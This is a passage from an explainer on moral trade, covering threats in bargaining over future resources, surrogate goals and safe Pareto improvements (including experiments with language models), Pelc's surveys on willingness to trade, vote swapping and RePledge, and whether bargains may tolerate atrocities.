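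Bads might weigh more than goods for several reasons. Some moral views give priority to preventing suffering. Others put an upper limit on value but no meaningful lower limit. Terrible experiences might also take fewer resources to produce than equally intense good ones. In draft work that accounts for uncertainty between moral views, MacAskill estimates that bads like suffering should get about 4 to 10 times as much weight as goods like happiness. By this estimate, executed threats that used 1 percent of resources would do limited damage.

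But the formula assumes that the other 99 percent goes to ideal uses, which is far too optimistic for many linear views. Suppose the supporters of a linear view control only a tenth of those remaining resources and consider the uses of the rest worthless. If *k* is 10, they value the future at 0.099 − 0.1 = −0.001, even though only 1 percent of resources went to executed threats.

Nobody can say with much confidence what *s* would be. Forethought notes that there is very little public writing on threats because just learning about the topic can sometimes make them more likely, which makes researchers reluctant to share their work widely. Moorhouse and MacAskill say they haven't looked into the issue in much depth, despite its importance.

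### Which views would lose the most?

Moorhouse and MacAskill judge how likely trade is to produce a mostly-great future under different types of moral view. For the verdicts in the middle column, they assume that executed threats use a small but meaningful fraction of resources.

| If the correct view is... | With executed threats | With such threats prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded above, counts goods and bads together, light bads | Mostly-great future likely | Mostly-great future within reach |
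| Bounded above, counts them together, heavy bads | Unlikely | Within reach |
| Bounded above, counts them separately, with a floor at least as far from zero as the ceiling | Unlikely, with value probably zero at most | Within reach |
| Bounded above, counts them separately, with no floor or a much deeper one | Unlikely, and probably worse than nothing | Within reach |
| Unbounded above, light bads | Uncertain, and unlikely unless the view combines unusually well with others | Probably out of reach |
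| Unbounded above, heavy bads | Unlikely | Probably out of reach |

Threats change the prospects of trade most for bounded views, which otherwise have the most to gain from it. If such a view counts bads separately from goods, a few executed threats can cancel everything good in the future, and extra good galaxies can't make up for them. On unbounded views, trade was unlikely to produce a mostly-great future even without threats.

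The right-hand column may be too optimistic for views that count goods and bads separately. On some of these views, one bad star system could destroy half the future's value, whether someone created it to carry out a threat or through carelessness. Preventing threats would help, but people would also have to prevent nearly every other serious wrong.

Because so many views are vulnerable to threats, Forethought concludes that people should try hard to prevent them, even at considerable cost.

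### Could the law ban threats?

Most legal systems already prohibit some kinds of extortion and blackmail. Threatening to commit a crime, especially a violent one, is often itself a crime. The law also recognises duress, where someone enters a contract unwillingly or with no reasonable alternative. But these rules still allow many kinds of pressure. In one of MacAskill's examples, Bob may lawfully ask Alice for money on the grounds that he will be sad without it, even if this distresses her. MacAskill suspects it would be very hard to draw an objective line that excluded every threat that could destroy a lot of value.

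Groups would also have to agree to the ban. If Alice and Bob can threaten each other equally, both have a reason to accept it. With a 10 percent chance of a breakdown, each can expect 47.9 galaxies' worth of value under mutual threats, compared with 50 under a ban that works.

The deal is harder to reach if only Alice can make a threat. With the same 10 percent chance of a breakdown, she can expect 58.45 and Bob 39.45, so she would refuse a simple ban that left them with 50 each. But if Bob gave her 9 galaxies to accept the ban, she would have 59 and he would have 41, and both would do better. The ban would remove the risk of an executed threat, but Bob would still be giving up galaxies because Alice has the power to harm him. Groups that expected this would have a reason to build up that power before anyone negotiated the ban.

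Forethought therefore doubts that every group would accept a legal system that reliably prevented such threats, or that the system would be stable.

### Refusing to pay

A group that can't rely on the law could commit to never giving in. In the example above, Alice's threat stops being worthwhile once she thinks Bob's chance of giving in is below 9 percent. He has to convince her that it's that low before she commits. If she can threaten many similar groups, she gains as long as more than one in eleven gives in, so a few refusals won't deter her. Each group that gives in makes threats against the others more attractive.

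Another danger, according to Baumann in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, is that threateners may punish groups that adopt refusal policies. These policies leave threateners worse off, so threateners may want to discourage other groups from adopting them. The punishment would target something the punished group really cares about. Baumann doesn't consider this objection decisive and thinks firm refusal might still be valuable.

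### Surrogate goals

Baumann prefers to start with a method that makes threats harmless even when they are carried out. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann coined the term "surrogate goal" in a blog post the following year. A surrogate goal is an extra goal that a party adopts so that others will threaten it instead of something that really matters. In Baumann's example, someone comes to care strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across, so an extortionist can threaten to make one. If the threat works, the extortionist gets paid as before. If it fails, the extortionist makes a harmless sphere.

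Surrogate goals don't stop extortion. Bob would still lose 9.5 galaxies in the earlier example, because he would take the new threat as seriously as the old one. But the surrogate goal would protect him from the worst outcome if the bargaining failed. Threateners lose nothing when he adopts the goal, so they have no reason to punish him for it.

People would find it hard to change their own values like this, so Baumann mainly has AI systems in mind. The surrogate goal has to meet several conditions:

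- It shouldn't distort ordinary decisions. The sphere is suitable because such objects hardly ever occur by chance. The system could also care about spheres only when someone makes them to carry out a threat.
- It should be separate from the original goals, so that one action can't threaten both. It should also have no upper limit. An extortionist who wants to raise the stakes can then threaten a bigger sphere instead of adding a threat against something real.
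- Others have to believe in it. Once the system cares about spheres, it has a reason to hide this, so it is easier to announce the change in advance. Threateners might also be able to check by running an accurate simulation of the system.
- Threats against it should be about as attractive as threats against the original goal. If they are less attractive, threateners may ignore the surrogate or punish its adoption. If they are more attractive, there will be more extortion.

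The last condition is hard to meet because the amount a threatener loses by carrying out a threat varies between threateners and changes with technology. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann 2019) examines cases where only the threatener knows how much it would lose by carrying out each threat. If a surrogate suits the average threatener, some others will still lose less by targeting the original goal. Making the surrogate more tempting would divert more of them, but it would also encourage extortion.

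This is even harder with many groups. Suppose ten groups all want to prevent suffering, and each adopts a different surrogate goal. A threat to cause suffering would put pressure on all ten, while a threat against one surrogate would affect only one group, so an extortionist might prefer to threaten suffering. The groups could all choose the same surrogate, but they would have to coordinate, and each might do better by secretly choosing a rarer one that attracted fewer threats.

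A system with a surrogate goal might also have an incentive to protect that goal with another surrogate, or to remove it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who independently proposed a similar idea, thought the idea failed because of this instability. Baumann thinks the system could avoid the problem by committing not to change its goals again, though he admits it isn't clear how to implement such a commitment.

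### Testing surrogate goals

Oesterheld and colleagues ran what they believe are the first experiments on surrogate goals. They wrote 101 scenarios in which someone threatens a language model's user, and tried to make the models respond to surrogate threats, which were threats to burn money, exactly as they would to threats of real harm. Explaining the idea in a prompt worked poorly. Further training on examples and a three-step method both worked much better. In the three-step method, the model checks for a surrogate threat, translates it into an ordinary threat, and responds to the translation in a fresh context that doesn't mention surrogate goals.

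The three-step method also had the fewest side effects. In situations that involved burning money but no threat, it changed the models' choices by roughly 1 to 5 percent, compared with about 9 percent for the trained models.

The researchers used older models, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and allowed them only to give in or refuse. The experiments show that a model can treat two kinds of threat alike in simple cases. They don't show whether real threateners would choose the harmless kind, as they must for surrogate goals to work.

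### Making a clash less costly

Surrogate goals are a special case of safe Pareto improvements. These are commitments that make every possible outcome at least as good for both sides, without settling who would have backed down. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show how this works in Chicken. The players agree in advance to write "dare" or "swerve" on paper, reveal their choices together, and let a binding agreement turn those choices into real actions:

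| Choices | Original payoffs | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

If both write "dare", the agreement gives them a 5 in 12 chance of a real clash and otherwise makes both swerve. The other improvements come from an extra move the second player has, which gives the first player 8 and the second 0. The second player would never choose this move alone, but it produces a higher total than any other outcome. The first player can give the second some of the 8, so that both do at least as well as before.

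Each original payoff *v* becomes 0.5*v* + 2.5, so the players face the same strategic choice as before. Even if each expects the other to swerve, both should accept the agreement. They couldn't agree on a simple coin toss to decide who swerves, because each would expect to do better without it.

This works only if the players can make binding agreements and would play the new game just as they would have played the old one. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) considers agents that can read each other's programs. Each agent can include a routine that looks for an outcome better for both if their usual strategies would clash. Under fairly mild assumptions about what the agents believe, each does best by accepting any such improvement at least until it gets as much as it would in the efficient outcome it likes least. In Chicken without the extra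 move, both players would then get at least 1 instead of −9. But they would have to include the routine before making commitments that left no room to renegotiate.

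## Do people accept moral trades, and is it right to make them?

Someone might refuse a moral trade even if they would gain a lot from it by their own moral view, because they think people shouldn't bargain over right and wrong. The political scientist Pelc (2025), in *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, ran two survey experiments with about 4,300 Americans to find out how common such refusals are.

### Would people cancel their donations?

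In the first survey, 2,244 people imagined having $100 to give to their own side of a political dispute, while someone else planned to give $100 to the other side. They considered a deal in which both would instead give the money to a charity that the respondent had picked from a children's hospital, an animal shelter and a conservation group. Among the half of respondents asked about donations to Democrats and Republicans, 86.2 percent would take the deal, compared with 73 percent of the half asked about donations for and against abortion rights.

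Pelc tried to make the deal less appealing in the second survey. He ran it in the first four days of November 2024, just before the presidential election, and recruited 2,139 self-identified Democrats and Republicans. The money would go to public parks, a cause he expected few people to feel strongly about. About 83 percent still accepted.

These figures probably overstate how many people would really trade. The money was imaginary, and respondents couldn't choose to give to the charity regardless of what Taylor did. Someone who already preferred helping a children's hospital to helping a political party would give up nothing by accepting the deal. People with strong views are the most likely to donate to a party, and they were less willing to trade. In the second survey, 78 percent of strong partisans accepted, compared with 88 percent of moderates.

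Pelc had expected that, and had also expected people to be more willing to trade with a strongly committed opponent, who would be giving up more. But 82 percent accepted when the opponent was moderate and 83 percent when the opponent was strongly committed. He suggests that people wanted the larger moral gain but disliked dealing with a committed opponent, and that these two effects cancelled out.

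The formula in his paper suggests a simpler explanation. Suppose a dollar given to a person's own party is worth *γ* to her, a dollar given to the other party is worth −*γ*, and a dollar given to the parks is worth *α*. Without a deal, the two donations cancel out and she scores 0. If both sides keep the deal, she scores 200*α*, however partisan she is. If she keeps it and her opponent cheats, she scores 100*α* − 100*γ*.

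Strong partisans therefore gain as much as anyone else from an honest deal, but lose more if the other side cheats. If *α* is 0.2, someone whose *γ* is 1 should accept only if she thinks her opponent is more than 67 percent likely to keep the deal. If her *γ* is 2, the threshold rises to 82 percent. Her opponent's strength of feeling doesn't enter her score. It matters only because a more committed opponent has more to gain by cheating.

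### What people object to

Pelc asked everyone in the first survey for their main reason to think twice about the deal:

| Main concern | Party donations | Abortion donations |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor might not keep the deal | 27% | 23% |
| People shouldn't make deals over political or moral beliefs | 14% | 17% |
| My side uses donations more effectively | 12% | 14% |
| I would be betraying my beliefs | 4% | 12% |
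| None of these | 43% | 34% |

Pelc concludes that practical worries matter more than moral ones, which is clear for party donations. But when the donations concerned abortion, the two moral objections together came to 29 percent, more than distrust of Taylor. Better monitoring could reassure people who fear cheating, but not people who think the deal itself is wrong.

Before they saw the deal, some respondents read a short description of logrolling, in which members of Congress agree to vote for each other's bills. Pelc expected this to make moral trade seem normal, but it made people less willing to trade. The drop was larger among people whose answers to six moral questions emphasised duties over results. Pelc found no drop among those who emphasised results, but there were few of them, and his estimate is so uncertain that they might have reacted just as strongly.

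In the second survey, atheists were also more willing to trade than believers, and believers were less willing the more important religion was to them. Pelc found weaker evidence that people who judge actions by their results are more willing to trade, with only a faint link in the first survey and none in the second.

He also tested whether completing a trade makes people less hostile to the other side. In the second survey, respondents said whether they thought some of the other party's points were valid and whether they would like to do a paid online task with someone like their opponent. Half answered before they saw the deal, and half answered after hearing that the opponent had agreed to it. Those who answered after the trade were slightly friendlier, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

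A later version of Pelc's paper, *Moral Trade Under Polarization*, is more hopeful and suggests that trading may foster political tolerance. Both versions describe two surveys of about 4,300 people around the 2024 election, so the new conclusion seems to rest on the same data. A better test would use real trades, repeated often enough for each side to see that the other had kept its word.

### When a higher offer makes things worse

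Some people treat certain values as sacred and refuse to weigh them against money or other ordinary goods. The psychologist Philip Tetlock calls choices that require such weighing taboo trade-offs. Pelc cites experiments by Tetlock and his colleagues in which people became more attached to a sacred value after being asked to consider compromising it. Pelc thinks the description of logrolling may have had a similar effect.

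Tomasik says that offering people money to give up something sacred seems to make them less willing to compromise. His examples are disputes over holy land and Iran's nuclear programme. People seem more willing to give up something sacred if the other side does too. He concludes that compromise is still possible but needs more than one common currency.

This is a problem for bargains over galaxies, because the calculations so far assume that a large enough offer always succeeds. If one of the two religions that want the same holy planet offers the other a thousand galaxies for it, the other may be offended, and a million galaxies may offend it more. The first religion might do better by offering to give up its claim to a different holy planet, even though one planet is worth almost nothing by comparison.

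Whether people accept a trade can also depend on how payment is made. In *Paying for Kidneys?*, Elías, Lacetera and Macis (2019) asked 2,666 US residents whether the law should allow payments to kidney donors. Many held the same view regardless of how many extra transplants would result, but about 18 percent would switch to supporting payments if the increase was large enough. Respondents especially disliked patients paying donors directly. Moral groups might likewise accept payments from a common fund that they would refuse from a rival. Ord suggests a virtual currency that people could exchange only for moral services, which might ease their discomfort about trading sacred things for ordinary ones.

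### Trades people have tried

Pelc thinks some forms of moral trade are already common. In 1987, the charity Conservation International bought $650,000 of Bolivia's debt at a discount, and Bolivia agreed to protect parts of the Amazon in return. Governments and charities have since made more than 140 such swaps. Pelc also counts trade agreements in which rich countries offer access to their markets in exchange for better labour or environmental standards. He argues that some of these standards reflect real moral concern, though critics often see them as a way to protect domestic industries. Most of these deals are mixed trades, since one side mainly gains money or access to markets.

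Voters have also traded with each other. In the 2000 US presidential election, some people preferred Al Gore to Ralph Nader and others preferred Nader to Gore, but both groups ranked George W. Bush last. A Nader supporter in a closely fought state could agree to vote for Gore if a Gore supporter in a safe state voted for Nader. This gave Gore a vote where it might decide the result without reducing Nader's share of the national vote, which had to reach 5 percent for him to qualify for federal funding. Thousands of people made offers through websites in 2000 and 2004. Several sites closed because their owners feared prosecution, but in 2007 a federal appeals court ruled that honest swaps were legal if no money changed hands.

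British voters did the same in 2024 through a group called Swap My Vote. Its founder said thousands of people were taking part, almost all of them on the progressive side, according to Byline Times' *Tens of Thousands Expected to ‘Vote Swap’* (2024). For that year's US election, Swap My Vote's *General Election 2024 is a wrap!* directed people to a sister site for voters who wanted to defeat Donald Trump. These swaps show that many people will trust a stranger to keep a promise nobody can check. But most swappers were allies trying to beat the same opponent, so the swaps are weaker evidence about trade between enemies.

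Eric Zolt, a professor of tax law, tried to get political opponents to trade through a website called RePledge. Donors would have pledged money to a presidential candidate and named a charity. If supporters of the other candidate pledged the same amount, all the money would go to charity. The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which regulates US campaign money, split 3–3 on the plan in 2012 but approved it three years later. The FEC's *AO 2015-08* (2015) gives an example in which supporters pledge $1,000 to one candidate and $700 to the other. Charities would receive $1,400, the first candidate the remaining $300, and the second nothing.

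Pelc reports that RePledge never ran because it lacked funds. Zolt had estimated the cost at $2 million, mostly for a system to take card payments.

Even with the money, RePledge might have had trouble with insincere pledges. Suppose a Democrat never gives to campaigns but always gives $100 to a hospital. She could pledge the $100 to the Democratic candidate and name the hospital as her charity. If a Republican's pledge matched hers, the hospital would get its money as usual and the Republican candidate would lose $100. Republicans could do the same, and sincere donors on both sides might then stop using the site.

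### Why such trades are rare

Tomasik had heard of couples who both stay at home on election day because their votes would cancel out, but he knew of no organisation that arranged something similar for donors on opposing sides. He suggests that nobody may have got round to it yet, or that each side may overestimate how much it achieves per dollar. Another possibility he gives is that one side really does achieve more per dollar, and the other doesn't want to admit this by accepting worse terms than one for one.

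Ord suggests letting donors name their own terms. A donor might offer to cancel a dollar of her own donation for every 80 cents the other side cancels. That would help if one side accepted that it was less effective. If both sides demanded $1.20 for each dollar of their own, no pledges would match.

Opposed groups may also do work that doesn't cancel out. Tomasik points out that Planned Parenthood, which supports abortion rights, provides many services besides political lobbying. A donor who pays for those services would lose their benefits if her gift went elsewhere.

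Tomasik's last suggestion, which he takes from a commenter on the forum LessWrong, is that people sometimes donate to show which side they are on. Someone who gives for this reason gets little from sending the same money to a hospital. This might help explain why so many people accept the deal in a survey and so few have tried to make one. Someone who makes a real deal with the other party might lose the approval of their friends, which isn't a risk when answering an anonymous survey about imaginary money.

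Polarisation also makes trades harder to find. Pelc argues that as more issues divide people along party lines, opponents have fewer causes they both support.

### Would richer and better-informed people trade more?

Some of these obstacles might not last. Reliable contracts could reassure people who fear cheating, and better forecasts could settle which side uses money more effectively. These two concerns account for 39 percent of answers about party donations and 37 percent of answers about abortion donations. But more information wouldn't necessarily change the minds of people who object to bargaining over moral beliefs.

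Income made no clear difference in either survey. That tells us little about people who own galaxies, since even the richest respondents were far poorer than that. Pelc suggests that as countries get richer, they care more about what happens outside their borders. Norway, for example, pays to reduce deforestation in Brazil. This concern makes new trades possible, but it could also make the Milky Way deal harder. The majority would sell fewer distant galaxies, and attach more conditions to those sales, if wealth made them care more about what happens there.

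The surveys also asked people to give up very little, and nobody had to promise to leave their opponents alone forever. When the subject changed from parties to abortion, acceptance fell by 13 points, and the share of people who mainly feared betraying their beliefs tripled. A permanent deal with a group whose practices seem monstrous might be much less popular. At most, Pelc's results show that ordinary people don't reject moral trade as such.

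### When is a moral trade permissible?

Ord argues that all the main kinds of moral theory can approve of moral trade. Consequentialists should welcome any trade that improves the outcome, since they usually don't mind who brings it about. They can even agree to do something they would normally consider wrong. A consequentialist vegetarian might eat meat once a month if ten other people gave it up in return. She would consider this right because fewer animals would suffer.

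Deontologists believe that some acts are wrong even when they lead to better results. A deontologist who thinks it is always wrong to eat meat would have to refuse a deal that required her to eat it, but she could still offer money or time. Ord accepts that she might care more about her own conduct than about other people's, and so gain less from trade. But if she avoids meat because she thinks it is wrong to make animals suffer, she presumably wants other people to stop eating it too.

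He also considers someone who thinks she must not lie, even to prevent suffering, but may persuade another person to lie. A trade would let her partner tell the lie instead. This works only if her moral view limits what she may do without condemning the same act in others. If she thinks lying is wrong for everyone, she is getting her partner to do wrong, and many deontologists would say that is also wrong.

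Another objection is that people should do the right thing for the right reasons. If Paul gives up meat only because Victoria makes donations in return, his diet may deserve little moral credit. Ord replies that Victoria may still deserve credit for persuading him, and that it would be strange to deny that a world where fewer animals suffer is better in any way. Society already gives people selfish reasons to behave well, such as the threat of prison for murder. Pelc adds that followers of Kant could approve of a trade because both sides choose it freely.

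Virtue ethicists, who focus on character, may not see paying a friend to avoid meat as especially compassionate. Ord answers with Aristotle's view that people become just by doing just things, even if they start for the wrong reasons. The friend might become more compassionate after years without meat. But habits can also make people worse. Someone who keeps a bargain by ignoring cruelty next door may gradually stop minding it.

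A trade can also satisfy everyone who makes it and still harm others. Ord thinks such harms are unlikely to outweigh the benefits if people with all kinds of views take part, especially since many trades will please outsiders too. This is less reassuring for beings that can't take part. If none of the traders care about digital minds, for example, they have no reason to protect them.

Ord also thinks that if there is a correct moral view, people's actual views probably cluster near it. If they didn't, moral education and careful reasoning would also make things worse, so it would be odd to blame trade in particular. This argument seems right for deals people can cancel, but a permanent division of the galaxies would be more dangerous, because people who later discovered a shared mistake might be unable to correct it.

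### Can a bargain leave atrocities in place?

Suppose two equally powerful groups divide 20 billion galaxies between them. One will fill its half with conscious minds that it keeps as slaves. The other considers slavery an atrocity, but the deal commits it to not intervening in those ten billion galaxies. Tomasik's compromises over wild animals and robots have the same problem on a smaller scale, since both leave some suffering in place.

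Defenders of the bargain can argue that fighting may be worse. If the two groups fight with even odds, there is a 50 percent chance of slavery in all 20 billion galaxies, or ten billion galaxies on average. An equal division leads to the same expected amount of slavery, but it rules out the worst case and avoids the harm of a war. If the slaveholders agreed to limit slavery to four billion galaxies in return for extra resources, the deal would lead to slavery in six billion fewer galaxies, on average, than fighting would.

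This defence gets weaker as the opponents of slavery get stronger. If they have a 95 percent chance of winning, a fight leaves one billion galaxies of slavery on average. They should then refuse any deal that allows more than that, unless the war itself would be terrible. A lower average amount of slavery also won't persuade anyone who believes that agreeing to slavery is wrong in itself.

The groups could instead agree to ban slavery and let each other do anything else. Whether this is feasible depends on how much slavery matters to the slaveholders. Suppose a galaxy without slaves is worth 90 percent as much to them as a galaxy with slaves. They would need 11.1 billion slave-free galaxies to be as well off as with ten billion galaxies of slaves, so their opponents could secure a complete ban by giving up about 1.1 billion galaxies. But if a slave-free galaxy is worth only half as much to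 them as one with slaves, they would need all 20 billion, and their opponents would have nothing left.

The groups also have to agree on what to exclude, which could be as hard as settling Annie's objection to Bob's temples. A ban covers only the wrongs that somebody recognises when the groups sign the agreement. If a digital mind can suffer but everyone thinks it can't, nobody will ask for a rule to protect it.

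Others might reply that tolerating an atrocity is different from taking part in one. Many deontologists believe that they must never enslave anyone, but not that they must stop all slavery whatever the consequences. People can also agree to live alongside practices they disapprove of, an arrangement that the philosopher John Rawls called a modus vivendi. Tomasik, for example, is willing to let others pursue space colonisation because they care about it so much, and he hopes that in return they will guard against future suffering.

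The distinction between doing and allowing harm doesn't help consequentialists, who hold themselves responsible for both. Even for deontologists, it excuses only part of a typical bargain over galaxies. If the slaveholders already own their galaxies, leaving them alone is a form of tolerance. Selling them more galaxies is harder to defend, because it gives them the means to enslave more minds. If both groups also build a system to enforce the deal, the opponents of slavery will have helped stop anyone from rescuing the slaves.

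People may also become too tolerant. In two experiments, Panizza, Dimant and colleagues (2026, *Pluralism Breeds Tolerance*) found that people condemned and punished wrongdoing less when they considered that others might think differently. Such tolerance could make it easier for moral groups to reach agreements. It is welcome when groups disagree about how to worship, since the worshippers have chosen their way of life. But the slaves in this example never agreed to anything, and the deal doesn't become fair to them just because it satisfies two powerful groups.
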